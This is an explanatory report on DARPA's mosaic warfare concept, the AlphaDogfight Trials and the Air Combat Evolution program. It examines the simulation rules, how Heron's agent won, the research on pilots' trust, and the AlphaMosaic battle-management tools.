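# DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials and Air Combat Evolution program as steps toward mosaic warfare

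## What is mosaic warfare, and what job does it give the pilot?

Mosaic warfare is a concept for organizing military forces that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) introduced in 2017. A mosaic force consists of many cheaper systems, some with crews and some without, that commanders can combine and recombine during a fight. In May 2019 DARPA announced the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, which aimed to automate air combat and build pilots' trust in that automation. A simulation contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, preceded the main program. DARPA presented both as steps toward mosaic warfare. Software would do the tactical flying, and the human pilot would become a battle manager, which DARPA also calls a "mission commander", who sets strategy, targets and tasks for several aircraft instead of flying one.

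Mosaic warfare came from DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, which develops technology that lets military systems fight as a network, including communications, surveillance, navigation, electronic warfare and command and control. Grayson (2020), the office's later director, described the purpose of this work in *Strategic Technology Office* as winning the competition against "peer adversaries", which in practice means China and Russia.

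### Why DARPA proposed a different kind of force

Tom Burns, then director of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, and his deputy, Dan Patt, presented mosaic warfare to about 300 innovators and entrepreneurs in Arlington, Virginia, in August 2017. According to DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for "Mosaic Warfare"* (2017), their starting point was that the technology the United States had relied on was losing its value. Stealth aircraft, advanced satellites and precision weapons had once set US forces apart, but other countries could now obtain comparable systems, and many of the components were sold commercially.

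The way the United States bought weapons made this worse. A major system could take decades to develop, while commercial electronics changed so quickly that the system might be obsolete on delivery. US forces also traditionally used one type of aircraft to provide a complete capability, so an enemy who shot down the aircraft removed all of that capability.

Burns and Patt proposed buying simpler systems in larger numbers and combining them to gain an advantage. Each system would be "attritable", a military term for equipment that a commander can accept losing. An enemy would have to prepare for many possible combinations and would gain little by destroying any one system. In C4ISRNET's *DARPA's mosaic warfare concept turns complexity into asymmetric advantage* (2017), Patt explained that engineering effort would move from fitting subsystems tightly into one platform to designing the network's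 connections and command arrangements.

The US military had linked separate weapons before. In an interview for *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018), Patt gave the example of Assault Breaker, a plan from after the Vietnam War to stop a large Soviet army with airborne sensors and missiles working together. He called that approach "very brittle" because engineers needed years to make one system work with another. In his view, common technical standards did not solve the problem, because they took a long time to agree on and someone would soon invent a device that did not fit them. DARPA therefore wanted tools that could connect systems when a commander needed them.

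### Puzzle pieces and tiles

Burns explained the idea to Magnuson by contrasting a jigsaw puzzle with a mosaic. Existing weapons, he said, were like puzzle pieces, each engineered to fit one place in the picture. A planner who lost one could not substitute another. A mosaic artist can use the same tile in many positions and pictures, and can replace it if it breaks.

Mosaic warfare would also change how planners think. In Breaking Defense's article *DARPA's Mosaic Warfare* (2019), Air Force Lt. Col. Dan Javorsek, a former F-22 test pilot who managed ACE, said planners were used to working out what was best for the F-22 in an operation. Under the mosaic concept, they would ask what the F-22 and each of its subsystems could best contribute to the battle.

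Burns illustrated the concept with a hypothetical fight between four F-16s and four enemy fighters. In a mosaic force, the Air Force might also send four relatively inexpensive uncrewed aircraft ahead of the F-16s, each with different sensors or weapons. The enemy would then have to assess eight aircraft and could not assume that they all did the same thing. The US commander would choose and position aircraft much as a football coach chooses and positions players for a particular play. Burns expected the mixed group to be more lethal and more likely to survive.

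Burns also acknowledged that US forces could not yet work this way. He said that in 2018 the Army could not even have an uncrewed vehicle spot an enemy tank and pass the coordinates to a launcher in the rear, because the interfaces could not carry that kind of information. John Waterston, another manager in the office, pointed to reports that the Air Force's two most advanced fighters, the F-22 and the F-35A, could not share data without giving up their stealth.

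### What separating the kill chain does

The military argument for tiles is based on the kill chain, the sequence of finding a target, deciding to attack it and striking it. DARPA's longer version has six steps (find, fix, target, track, engage and assess), but sensing, deciding and acting are enough for most purposes.

A conventional fighter performs every function in an attack itself, from detecting a target to firing at it. *Mosaic Warfare*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article adapted from a 2019 study by the Mitchell Institute, an airpower research organization, uses the F-15 as an example. The radar detects another aircraft, the fire-control computer processes and displays the radar return, the pilot decides what to do, and a missile carries out the decision. In a mosaic force, different aircraft connected by data links could perform these functions.

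Suppose three aircraft each have a sensor, a human decision-maker and a weapon, but share no data. Each aircraft can complete the kill chain only with its own parts, so the force has 3 ways to complete it. If the aircraft can all exchange data, any sensor can inform any decision-maker, and any decision-maker can direct any weapon, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways. If the enemy then destroys one sensor, 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ways remain.

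| Losses | Ways left with three self-contained aircraft | Ways left with all functions linked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 27 |
| One sensor | 2 | 18 |
| One sensor, one decider and one shooter, each from a different aircraft | 0 | 8 |

Losing one sensor removes a third of the options in both cases, but scattered damage affects self-contained aircraft more. A self-contained aircraft with a broken radar still has a working missile but cannot find a target for it. In the linked force, another sensor can take over, so the missile remains useful.

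Patt was using this reasoning when he told Magnuson that separating the functions would create "thousands upon thousands of connections". The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten sensors, ten deciders and ten shooters give 1,000 combinations. These are alternative ways to make an attack, so they don't increase the number of attacks the force can make at once. If each of the three shooters has one missile, the force can still make only three attacks.

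The count of 27 combinations also depends on all 18 links working, nine from sensors to deciders and nine from deciders to shooters. Jamming removes three combinations if it cuts one link, and nine if it isolates one decider. If it cuts every link and each function is on a separate aircraft, the linked force cannot complete the chain, while the three self-contained aircraft would still have three ways to complete it.

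*Mosaic Warfare* (2020), a DARPA-sponsored study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, treats this dependence as a serious constraint. Clark, Patt and Schramm, who wrote it after Patt had left DARPA, expected an enemy to disrupt communications often, so they proposed giving each commander only the forces he or she could reach at the time. They still regarded the US military's many incompatible communication standards as a significant obstacle.

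The Navy had already shown that one kill chain can run across several platforms. *Distributed Kill Chains*, a RAND Corporation study by O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, examines a Navy project for defense against cruise missiles and other distant air threats. In one engagement, an F-35 detected an incoming threat and sent the targeting information to a ground station, which launched an interceptor missile and guided it. The Navy had worked on the project since 1996, and its engineers carefully defined and tested each chain in advance. Mosaic warfare would require several choices for every part of the chain, including parts designed after the network was built.

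### From flying an aircraft to managing a battle

Commanders have more decisions to make when more combinations are possible. O'Donoughue and colleagues reproduced a DARPA scheme with four stages of development, from fixed links like the Navy's to mosaic warfare, in which commanders assemble new combinations during a campaign. DARPA listed the capacity of the human decision-makers as the obstacle for the last stage.

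Clark and colleagues called their proposed division of work "human command and machine control". A commander would choose the overall approach and enter the tasks into a control system. The system would check what the available units could contribute, much as a ride-sharing service looks for a driver, and propose one or more plans. The commander would accept a plan or change the tasks and run the process again. Without this help, they argued, commanders would struggle to manage so many separate units. Junior commanders would have the most difficulty because they have no planning staff.

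One of the forces that Clark and colleagues described replaces a pair of strike fighters with a single fighter, a group of long-range missiles and several uncrewed aircraft that carry sensors and jamming equipment. The fighter acts as the command post, so its pilot has to direct the group from the cockpit, possibly while under attack.

ACE applied the same division of labor to air combat. According to DARPA's official program page, *ACE*, a human may develop the strategy for an engagement, select and prioritize targets, and choose the best weapon, while the autonomous system handles the details of maneuver and engagement tactics. The word "may" permits human control over targets and weapons but does not require it.

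This arrangement covers the pilot's own aircraft as well as the uncrewed ones. DARPA wanted the pilot to be able to attend to the wider air battle while all of these aircraft were in individual fights. If software flew only the uncrewed aircraft, an attack on the pilot's own jet would force the pilot back into flying just when the other aircraft also needed direction. Automating both would leave the pilot to decide for the group which targets matter, which aircraft should deal with them, and with what weapon. This is why DARPA described the change as one from "single platform operator to mission commander".

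Specialist crews on large aircraft did much of the Air Force's battle management, including on the E-8C JSTARS, a converted airliner with a ground-surveillance radar. The Mitchell Institute's researchers considered the E-8C a vulnerable place to concentrate this work and wanted to spread it across the fleet. Giving fighter pilots part of the work follows from that aim, provided they have enough attention to spare.

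### Why trust came first

A pilot who doubts the software will keep watching it and have little attention left for the battle. DARPA therefore treated pilots' distrust of complex autonomy as the obstacle to this arrangement. *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), DARPA's announcement of ACE, quotes Javorsek calling the ability to trust autonomy "critical" to a future in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft fight together. DARPA assumed this distrust without citing a survey of pilots, and made measuring trust one of the program's tasks.

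DARPA said in its June 2019 call for proposals, reproduced in HigherGov's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE)* (2019), that operators generally trusted the automation they already had, which it called "physics-based". One example is the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. A pilot can understand in advance when and why it will act.

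Combat software is harder to predict. In *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith*, Javorsek (2022) compared several ways of building it. Systems that follow written rules are predictable and easy to explain but produce nothing new. Systems that rely fully on deep reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, may find new tactics but offer very little explanation of them. An unexpected maneuver may help against an enemy, but the pilot on board cannot easily tell whether it is a clever move or a fault.

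Experience can make up for a lack of explanation, but the Air Force had little experience. Javorsek compared its position with that of self-driving car developers, who had spent about 20 years testing thousands of vehicles over hundreds of millions of miles, with people ready to take over. For the equivalent step in air combat, he counted one modified F-16 and "very few" flight hours, with two jet trainers to come from ACE. The first aircraft autopilot dates from 1912 and cruise control for cars from 1945, but he judged that air combat had since fallen behind.

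Trusting software beyond its abilities, the "blind faith" of Javorsek's title, also puts a pilot in danger. ACE aimed for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well a system performs. DARPA planned to build this trust through dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft in sight of each other, before moving on to combat at longer distances.

ACE was one of several mosaic programs in the Strategic Technology Office. The ones DARPA had listed in 2017 were mainly about combining systems, planning their use and keeping them in communication, while ACE was about whether a pilot would hand over the flying.

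## How did the vision shape the AlphaDogfight Trials?

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, teams of developers built software agents that controlled aircraft in simulated one-on-one dogfights. This was an unusual first step toward mosaic warfare, because DARPA expected dogfights to be rare in future and a fighter in a one-on-one dogfight has no other forces to combine with.

### Why DARPA started with a dogfight

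DARPA chose dogfighting mainly to build pilots' trust in the agents. Air forces teach new pilots to dogfight as soon as they can take off, navigate and land because, according to DARPA, the dogfight is "a crucible where pilot performance and trust can be refined". DARPA wanted agents to learn in a similar order, starting with basic maneuvers, before it asked pilots to hand over anything more complicated.

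A dogfight also suited the software. It has a clear objective, and the physical limits of the aircraft restrict what can happen. Its outcome can be measured, which provides the score that reinforcement learning depends on. In Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential for Teaming With Humans*, Grayson called dogfighting "a closed-world problem" that an algorithm can learn very well, but he thought machines were still a long way from battle management and intuitive decisions. The contest therefore covered the part of the pilot's job that the mosaic concept assigned to software.

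Javorsek told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the dogfight was a "gateway" to more demanding tasks, such as suppressing enemy air defenses. He said other autonomy projects tended to skip the intermediate steps.

This reasoning takes a connection that pilots have observed in people and applies it to software. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, Commander Price wrote that he had never met a pilot who was above average at dogfighting but struggled with other missions. A person who dogfights well has probably also learned to keep track of a confusing situation under stress. An agent trained only to dogfight may fight well without that wider ability, so a pilot who judged it as he would a colleague could trust it too much.

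### Three questions and the design of the contest

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulation and ran the contest for DARPA. In the laboratory's account, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, list three questions that the contest was meant to answer:

- whether developers could teach an AI algorithm to fight within visual range
- whether DARPA could attract a diverse set of companies, including some from outside the traditional defense industry
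- whether a new kind of program structure could speed up development.

DARPA sought newcomers through AFWERX, an Air Force office that works with startups, and chose eight teams from a larger pool. They included Lockheed Martin, a large defense contractor, and the Georgia Tech Research Institute. The other six were Heron Systems, PhysicsAI, SoarTech, EpiSci, Perspecta Labs and Aurora Flight Sciences. The smallest company had four people, and Heron had about 30.

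DARPA (2019) hoped some of these teams would later bid for ACE's algorithm contracts. It described the trials as "related to" ACE but "not formally part of it", and companies could bid for ACE without having competed in the trials. Johns Hopkins APL later called the trials part of ACE in its press release on the final.

DARPA offered no prize money. Javorsek called the final fight, between the winning agent and a human fighter pilot, the "grand prize". The winners also received his old flight helmet with their company's logo on it, according to *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020).

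Teams had frequent chances to compare their work. They all used the same simulation, and APL gave them practice opponents before the first trial. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile. The most advanced had learned by fighting earlier versions of itself. The teams faced APL's agents in November 2019 and January 2020, and each other in a practice round in May. DeMay and colleagues thought this structure motivated the teams and that a single delivery at the end would probably have produced less. However, they had no conventionally run project to compare it with, and their own laboratory had organized the contest.

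The organizers presented the trials as an e-sports event, with live commentary from a studio desk modeled on the television program *SportsCenter*. Experts explained air combat and machine learning to viewers. The final had drawn more than 440,000 YouTube views by the time APL wrote its account.

DARPA particularly wanted fighter pilots to watch. It had planned to hold the last matches at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where pilots would observe and critique a fight between the winning agent and a pilot from the Air Force Weapons School, which trains expert instructors. The COVID-19 pandemic forced the event online. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020), Javorsek said the trials were "all about increasing trust in AI", whether the human or the machine won.

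### How the simulation decided a fight

According to the Lockheed Martin team's paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), each agent could adjust its aircraft's throttle and control surfaces 50 times per simulated second. The simulation supplied the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, without the errors of real sensors. The teams flew F-15 models in the first trial and F-16 models after that.

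The aircraft had a simplified gun with no trigger. A cone two degrees wide extended from the nose, so an agent had to point within one degree of its opponent. An opponent inside the cone at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet lost health continuously. If *d* is the distance in feet, the damage per second was:

(3000 − *d*) / 2500

At 1,000 feet the rate is (3000 − 1000) / 2500 = 0.8 per second. At 2,500 feet it is (3000 − 2500) / 2500 = 0.2, a quarter as much.

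| Distance (feet) | Damage per second | Seconds of accurate aim to remove one unit of health |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2,500 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | no damage |

An agent won when its opponent ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the "hard deck". A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

The damage formula depends on distance but not on the direction of the attack. Fighter pilots usually try to get behind an opponent, where the opponent cannot shoot at them. Under these rules a shot from the front did just as much damage, and an agent could take it on the first pass, before either aircraft had turned. The opponent could also shoot during that pass, and at the same distance it did damage at the same rate, so the aircraft that kept the other in its cone longer did more damage.

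The rules rewarded an agent for aiming precisely and turning away late. If two aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of 1,000 feet per second, they close from 3,000 to 500 feet in 2.5 seconds, while the damage rate rises steadily from 0 to 1 unit per second. An agent that aims accurately throughout does 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 units of damage. If it turns away at 800 feet, it misses only the last 0.3 seconds but loses about 0.28 units, or 23 percent of the total.

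### How Heron won

At the first trial, the agents struggled simply to fly. By the second, Javorsek told Aviation Week, DARPA's pilots saw moves that looked much like basic fighter maneuvers. Heron trained its agent, Falco, using only reinforcement learning, in billions of simulated dogfights against 102 other agents. Janes reported that some rivals relied on expert systems, which follow rules written by people, while others combined methods.

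The final event took place on August 18–20, 2020. On the last day, Heron beat Aurora 17–2 and Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2 in the semifinals. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 for the championship.

Head-on passes decided most of the championship fights. Pope and colleagues found that their Lockheed Martin agent scored 7 percent more shots than Heron's, but from farther away, so each did less damage on average. Inside about 800 feet, it tended to stop attacking and position itself for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. When the Lockheed Martin agent survived the first exchange, it usually gained the advantage.

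The team suspected its own training method, which gave the simulated aircraft ten times their normal health so that the agent would get more practice at shooting and evading. The agent apparently learned to value its future position over immediate damage, but in the contest it often didn't survive long enough to benefit from that position.

Heron's agent, Falco, adjusted the controls about 10 times a second, while many competitors appeared to use all 50 opportunities each second. Benjamin Bell, Falco's lead developer, said the smoother control also helped Falco keep its opponent in the cone during fractions of a second when the other aircraft's aim had slipped.

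Heron's agent then fought "Banger", a District of Columbia Air National Guard pilot who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Weapons School's instructor course. The agent won all five fights, which started from neutral positions at different altitudes. By Price's count, the agent had 15 valid opportunities to use its gun and the pilot had none.

Only the last fight lasted long. Banger maneuvered aggressively to survive the early passes and took the fight down toward the 1,000-foot floor. This was a sensible test, because Heron's agents had hit the floor in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. Heron had since trained them to avoid it. The pilot could adapt during the event, but the rules barred the agents from learning.

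If two opponents were evenly matched, a given side would win 5–0 only about once in 32 matches, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, which suggests that the result did not depend on something peculiar to Heron's software. But both results came from the same simulation, so they can't show how an agent would perform against other pilots in real aircraft.

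### Objections to the simulation

Pilots and journalists objected to the contest's realism almost immediately, and the organizers accepted much of the criticism. Javorsek said the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone.

Perfect information was probably the agents' greatest advantage. In a real fight, a pilot or a sensor has to find the opponent and estimate its movement, and either can make mistakes. APL tried to make the fight fairer by giving Banger similar information in his headset. An icon pointed toward the opponent when it was out of view, and a red overlay flashed when he was being hit. He still had to read the display, decide what to do and move the controls, while the agent received the numbers directly. DeMay and colleagues concluded that the top agents could beat expert pilots, but acknowledged that perfect information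 was unrealistic.

The fight also allowed only guns and made them very easy to use. The Aviationist's *Let's Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) argued that damage without a trigger pull made the agent's task easier. Bell explained that an agent has very few examples from which to learn when to fire, and the damage cone avoided that problem. This was a reasonable shortcut for a one-year contest, but it removed the decision of when to fire, which a real weapon requires.

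The virtual-reality cockpit both helped and hindered the human pilot, and nobody measured which effect was larger. It spared Banger the forces of a hard turn, which in the last fight would have reached nine times the force of gravity. Price described holding that load for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge and then going home for a nap. But former F-16 pilot C.W. Lemoine pointed out that fighter pilots don't practice dogfights in simulators, because simulators lack the noise, motion and field of view that pilots rely on in the air.

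The most serious disagreement was about head-on attacks. Air Force training rules forbid pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other and limit gunshots from the front. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent sometimes turned away within 100 feet of a collision. Banger said that years of following the rules had made him reluctant to fly this way and that the agent exploited his reluctance.

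Javorsek replied that this was "exactly what we want", because the agents could explore tactics that the Air Force considers too risky to practice. The training limits do not apply in real combat, so the agents were not cheating. But besides making training safer, they serve a purpose in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris. Pope and colleagues list gun damage and flying below the altitude floor as the ways to lose, with no penalty for a near miss or debris.

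Javorsek's reply is therefore stronger for cheap uncrewed aircraft than for ACE's central arrangement, in which software flies a jet with a pilot on board. A commander might accept losing an uncrewed aircraft in exchange for an enemy fighter, but a battle manager inside the jet would not want the agent to make that trade. Banger saw the same distinction and said he would "love" to have an autonomous system take the head-on shot for him. The Lockheed Martin team suggested that its more cautious agent, which placed second in the contest, could suit missions where self-preservation matters most.

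DARPA officials drew different conclusions about how soon the military could use the technology. When he opened the competition, David Honey, the agency's acting deputy director, said the tools were "now ready" for weapons designers. After the final, Javorsek said even a finished system would need about ten years to reach a combat fighter such as the F-16, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He expected uncrewed aircraft to receive it first.

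### No battle to manage

The trials did not test mosaic warfare. Each side had one aircraft, a puzzle piece in Burns's terms, which had to perform every function itself. The agents had no teammates, no data links that an enemy could jam, and no choice of target or weapon. Better sensors and a realistic gun would have improved the simulation without changing any of this.

The contest also did not test the pilot as a battle manager. ACE was meant to put a pilot and an agent on the same side, with the pilot directing other aircraft while the agent flew. In the contest they were opponents, and the pilot only flew. It therefore produced no evidence about whether a pilot would leave the flying to an agent or use the freed time well.

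The trials provided only limited evidence about trust. Javorsek told Aviation Week that he would consider the event a success if it had convinced "even a couple of pilots" that the agent was making intelligent decisions. Banger said afterward that denying he trusted the AI's fine control and its ability to score kills would show "a lack of integrity." This is a meaningful concession from an expert who had just lost, but it covers a narrow skill. Calibrated trust also requires a pilot to know when the agent will fail, and a 5–0 victory reveals little about that.

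DARPA's statements after the event mostly stayed within these limits. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek said the agent had won in a "limited environment" and DARPA could now begin teaming humans with machines. Grayson placed the trials within the mosaic warfare vision and said they had "laid a strong foundation for further algorithm development" in ACE. The results support that claim, since teams had built capable dogfighting agents in less than a year.

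Javorsek went further the next March in a conference presentation, *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (Javorsek, 2021). He listed as "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance would lose to an opponent who had it. The trials had not tested this, because no pilot in them had AI assistance. He listed the human's place in the system as "debatable", and this was the question most relevant to mosaic warfare.

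The contest succeeded in recruiting developers. When DARPA (2020) announced ACE's algorithm contracts in November, four of the five winners had competed in the trials: EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron and PhysicsAI. The fifth, Boeing, owned Aurora, which had also competed. The winners' agents would have to progress from one-on-one dogfights to fights of two against one and two against two. DARPA assigned SoarTech, another of the eight teams, to measure pilots' trust, and Lockheed Martin and Dynetics to study how well the algorithms would scale to larger forces.

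## How much of the battle manager's job has been tested?

A battle manager needs an agent that can fly the jet, enough trust in the agent to leave it alone, and tools for directing other aircraft. DARPA divided ACE into four technical areas, which covered these three needs and the jets used for testing.

| Technical area | Work | Main developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Combat algorithms | Agents that fly dogfights | Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron, PhysicsAI |
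| 2. Trust | Measuring and adjusting pilots' trust in those agents | SoarTech, with Collins Aerospace, the University of Iowa and Raytheon |
| 3. Scaling to many aircraft (AlphaMosaic) | AI support for a pilot who commands a large force | Dynetics, Lockheed Martin |
| 4. Full-scale test aircraft | Jets that an agent can fly with a pilot aboard | Calspan |

DARPA planned to take the agents from simulations to small uncrewed aircraft and then to full-size jets. In an April 2021 press release, Johns Hopkins APL expected agents to fly L-39 jet trainers against real adversaries in late 2023 and 2024. The simulated fights had already become more complicated in February 2021, when the teams' agents flew two F-16s against a single enemy. They now had to cooperate with a teammate, and they had a missile as well as a gun.

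In February 2022 DARPA invited bids for the full-scale aircraft in a notice titled *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4* (2022). The aircraft were meant to support autonomous maneuvering within visual range and research on trust. DARPA expected this work not to depend on AlphaMosaic. This was sensible, because a delay in the battle management software would not ground the jets. But it also meant that live flying and battle management advanced separately, so ACE could succeed at live flying without having tested battle management.

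### How ACE measured trust

ACE's trust experiments used a setup called the dual operational task, in which a pilot divides attention between a dogfight and a simulated mission commander's job. It works as follows:

1. An agent, or a person standing in for one, flies the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight.
2. The pilot works on the mission commander's task at the same time.
3. The pilot chooses how often to check on the dogfight and can take over the flying at any time.
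4. Sensors record where the pilot looks and physical signs such as heart rate. The researchers also record takeovers and performance on the mission task.
5. The researchers use these records to estimate the pilot's trust, and then compare it with how well the agent is performing.

The method relies on attention being limited. A pilot who keeps looking back at the dogfight has less time for the mission task, so the glances show distrust that the pilot might not report in a questionnaire.

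The last step is the hardest. A pilot who ignores the dogfight may have judged the agent correctly or may be trusting it blindly, and the pilot's behavior can look the same in both cases. In Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a SoarTech presentation, the definition of miscalibrated trust uses three probabilities of success:

- *P*auto is the agent's actual probability of success.
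- *P*trust is the pilot's estimate of that probability.
- *P*man is the pilot's own probability of success when flying manually.

The pilot trusts the agent too much if *P*trust > *P*man > *P*auto, and too little if *P*trust < *P*man < *P*auto. Suppose a pilot would win 60 percent of fights by flying manually. If the pilot thinks the agent would win 80 percent but it would really win 40 percent, the pilot will leave it in control when taking over would be better. If the pilot thinks the agent would win 50 percent but it would really win 80 percent, the pilot will take over unnecessarily.

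This definition covers only the dogfight. Under it, a pilot who would win 65 percent of fights manually should take over from an agent that would win 60 percent, even if that leaves nobody directing the other aircraft. A battle manager might reasonably accept the slightly worse odds to keep directing them. To judge that choice, researchers would also have to measure how much the pilot's attention is worth to the rest of the force.

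### What the trust experiments found

Johns Hopkins APL described the first trust flights, in which a pilot acted as the AI and flew combat maneuvers in an L-29 jet trainer while sensors measured the physical responses of a test pilot in the back seat. This let the research start without waiting for a working agent, and it exposed the test pilots to real forces and risk. However, a pilot can probably predict another human's flying more easily than that of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and unpredictability was one of the main reasons DARPA expected pilots to distrust such agents.

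*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. The pilots performed a mission manager's task while monitoring the autonomy that controlled their own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers identified three possible indicators of trust: how pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they cross-checked it, and their mental workload. They compared these with conventional subjective measures.

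The experiment showed that researchers could measure signs of trust during a flight. It did not establish whether the pilots trusted the agent the right amount, which Highland and colleagues left to future work. Their article appeared about two months before ACE's agents first flew a full-size jet, so a human pilot was probably moving the controls in this experiment too.

The opponent can also affect how pilots judge an agent. Lyons, Highland and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario*, asked six Test Pilot School students to rate the behavior of a human pilot who flew under an agent's direction. The ratings varied across three levels of adversary difficulty. Six people are too few to generalize from, but the result is a reason to be careful about trust built against one kind of opponent.

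SoarTech tried to correct trust through the pilot's display. Its virtual-reality prototype showed whether the agent classified its position as offensive, neutral or defensive, its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and a warning of upcoming hard turns. According to Taylor, pilots found the first indicator useful, although some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The chance of winning was difficult to compute and would help only if it was reliable, and the turn warning was not fully working when the pilots tried it. Taylor did not report the number of pilots or any statistics.

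Taylor also pointed out that a calibration system must sometimes tell a pilot to trust the agent less. In combat, this would interrupt the battle manager's other work, possibly when the other aircraft also need orders.

More recently, Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helped pilots divide their attention. The pilots completed combat-related tasks during live maneuvers, with and without the system, while agents were "simulated to be in control" of the aircraft. With the system, the pilots performed better on their tasks, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload. This suggests that a better cockpit can free some of the attention a battle manager needs. But more trust is better only if the agent deserves it, and the experiment could not test that because the agents' control was simulated.

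These experiments tested pilots' trust in the autonomy and little of their skill at command. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), software from Dynetics and SoarTech would let pilots perform the mission commander task, but the research focused on their trust in the dogfighting autonomy. The command task served mainly to draw the pilot's attention away from the dogfight, so a pilot could do well at it without showing the ability to direct a real force.

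### AlphaMosaic

AlphaMosaic was the part of ACE closest to mosaic warfare. Dynetics, a subsidiary of the defense contractor Leidos, won a first contract worth $12.3 million, and its program manager said the work would help the US military "expand their advantage in the evolution of Mosaic warfare", according to Shephard Media's *Dynetics secures DARPA Air Combat Evolution Phase 1*. Airforce Technology gave the contract's length as 18 months.

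In February 2022 Dynetics announced a second contract, worth $2.6 million over 16 months. The company's release, *Dynetics Selected for the 2nd Phase of Darpa's Ace Program* (ASDNews, 2022), described the goal as battle management software that would let one pilot command many aircraft fighting together. The average monthly value of the work fell from about $680,000 to about $160,000, just as Dynetics turned to how people and the software interact. The two phases involved different tasks, so the drop does not prove that DARPA had lost interest, but $2.6 million was a small budget for the concept's central problem.

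Dynetics said its first-phase work had shown that AI could select air combat forces, plan strategy and execute tactics. It did not say how large the simulated forces were, how often they won or how the AI's plans compared with those of human commanders, so the result is hard to judge. For example, a system that can select forces from a few aircraft may not be able to select them from dozens.

The second phase was supposed to study how human battle managers and AlphaMosaic work together. Dynetics called these people "air battle managers", a specialist job in the Air Force that is separate from flying a fighter. A specialist could give the software full attention, while ACE's pilot would have to use it in a jet that might be in a dogfight. A third phase, if it went ahead, would add crewed flight and more complex cooperation between people and machines.

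AlphaMosaic has had some testing outside simulation. By early 2022, Dynetics had begun preparing parts of it for flight tests in fighters. These parts gave pilots a shared picture of what their group faced and coordinated which aircraft was responsible for which target. Leidos later demonstrated AlphaMosaic on an F-15EX, a new version of the F-15, as part of ACE. Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025) called the demonstration successful but gave no measurements. By 2025, the Air Force was testing AlphaMosaic and a related application called JARVIS, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Testing Leidos’ AlphaMosaic AI Battle Management*, and Leidos aimed to field the software from 2027.

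DARPA tried something similar in 1983, when it began a program that included the Pilot's Associate, a set of five expert systems meant to help pilots plan and make decisions. According to Forecast International, the systems could not coordinate well and sometimes gave the pilot contradictory recommendations. AlphaMosaic also appears to combine several cooperating agents, so contradictory advice is an obvious thing to test for.

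The F-15EX demonstration tested command tools. The dogfighting agents flew a different jet, the X-62A. ACE's full arrangement would need both kinds of software in one cockpit, and other aircraft for the pilot to direct.

### The X-62A dogfights

ACE's agents flew a full-size jet earlier than the L-39 schedule had suggested. The jet was the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. Trimble reported in *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* that four companies' agents flew it over a 17-hour period in early December 2022.

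The first dogfights between the X-62A and a crewed F-16 followed in 2023. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the teams made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The rapid changes were useful for development, but the 21 flights were not repeated trials of one finished agent. A pilot who had learned how one version behaved might have had to learn again for the next.

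The crews began with defensive maneuvers and then moved to offensive, nose-to-nose engagements. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in about 1.1 seconds. This was a demanding test of safe flying, but 2,000 feet is four times the 500-foot separation that Air Force training rules require, and much farther apart than the simulated passes in which Heron's agent had done so well. The flights did not show whether such close passes would work with real aircraft.

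Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disengage the agent, but they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the agents flew safely under those conditions. A battle manager, however, has to trust the agents enough to stop watching them, and the flights are weaker evidence for that kind of trust because the safety pilots' job was to keep watching.

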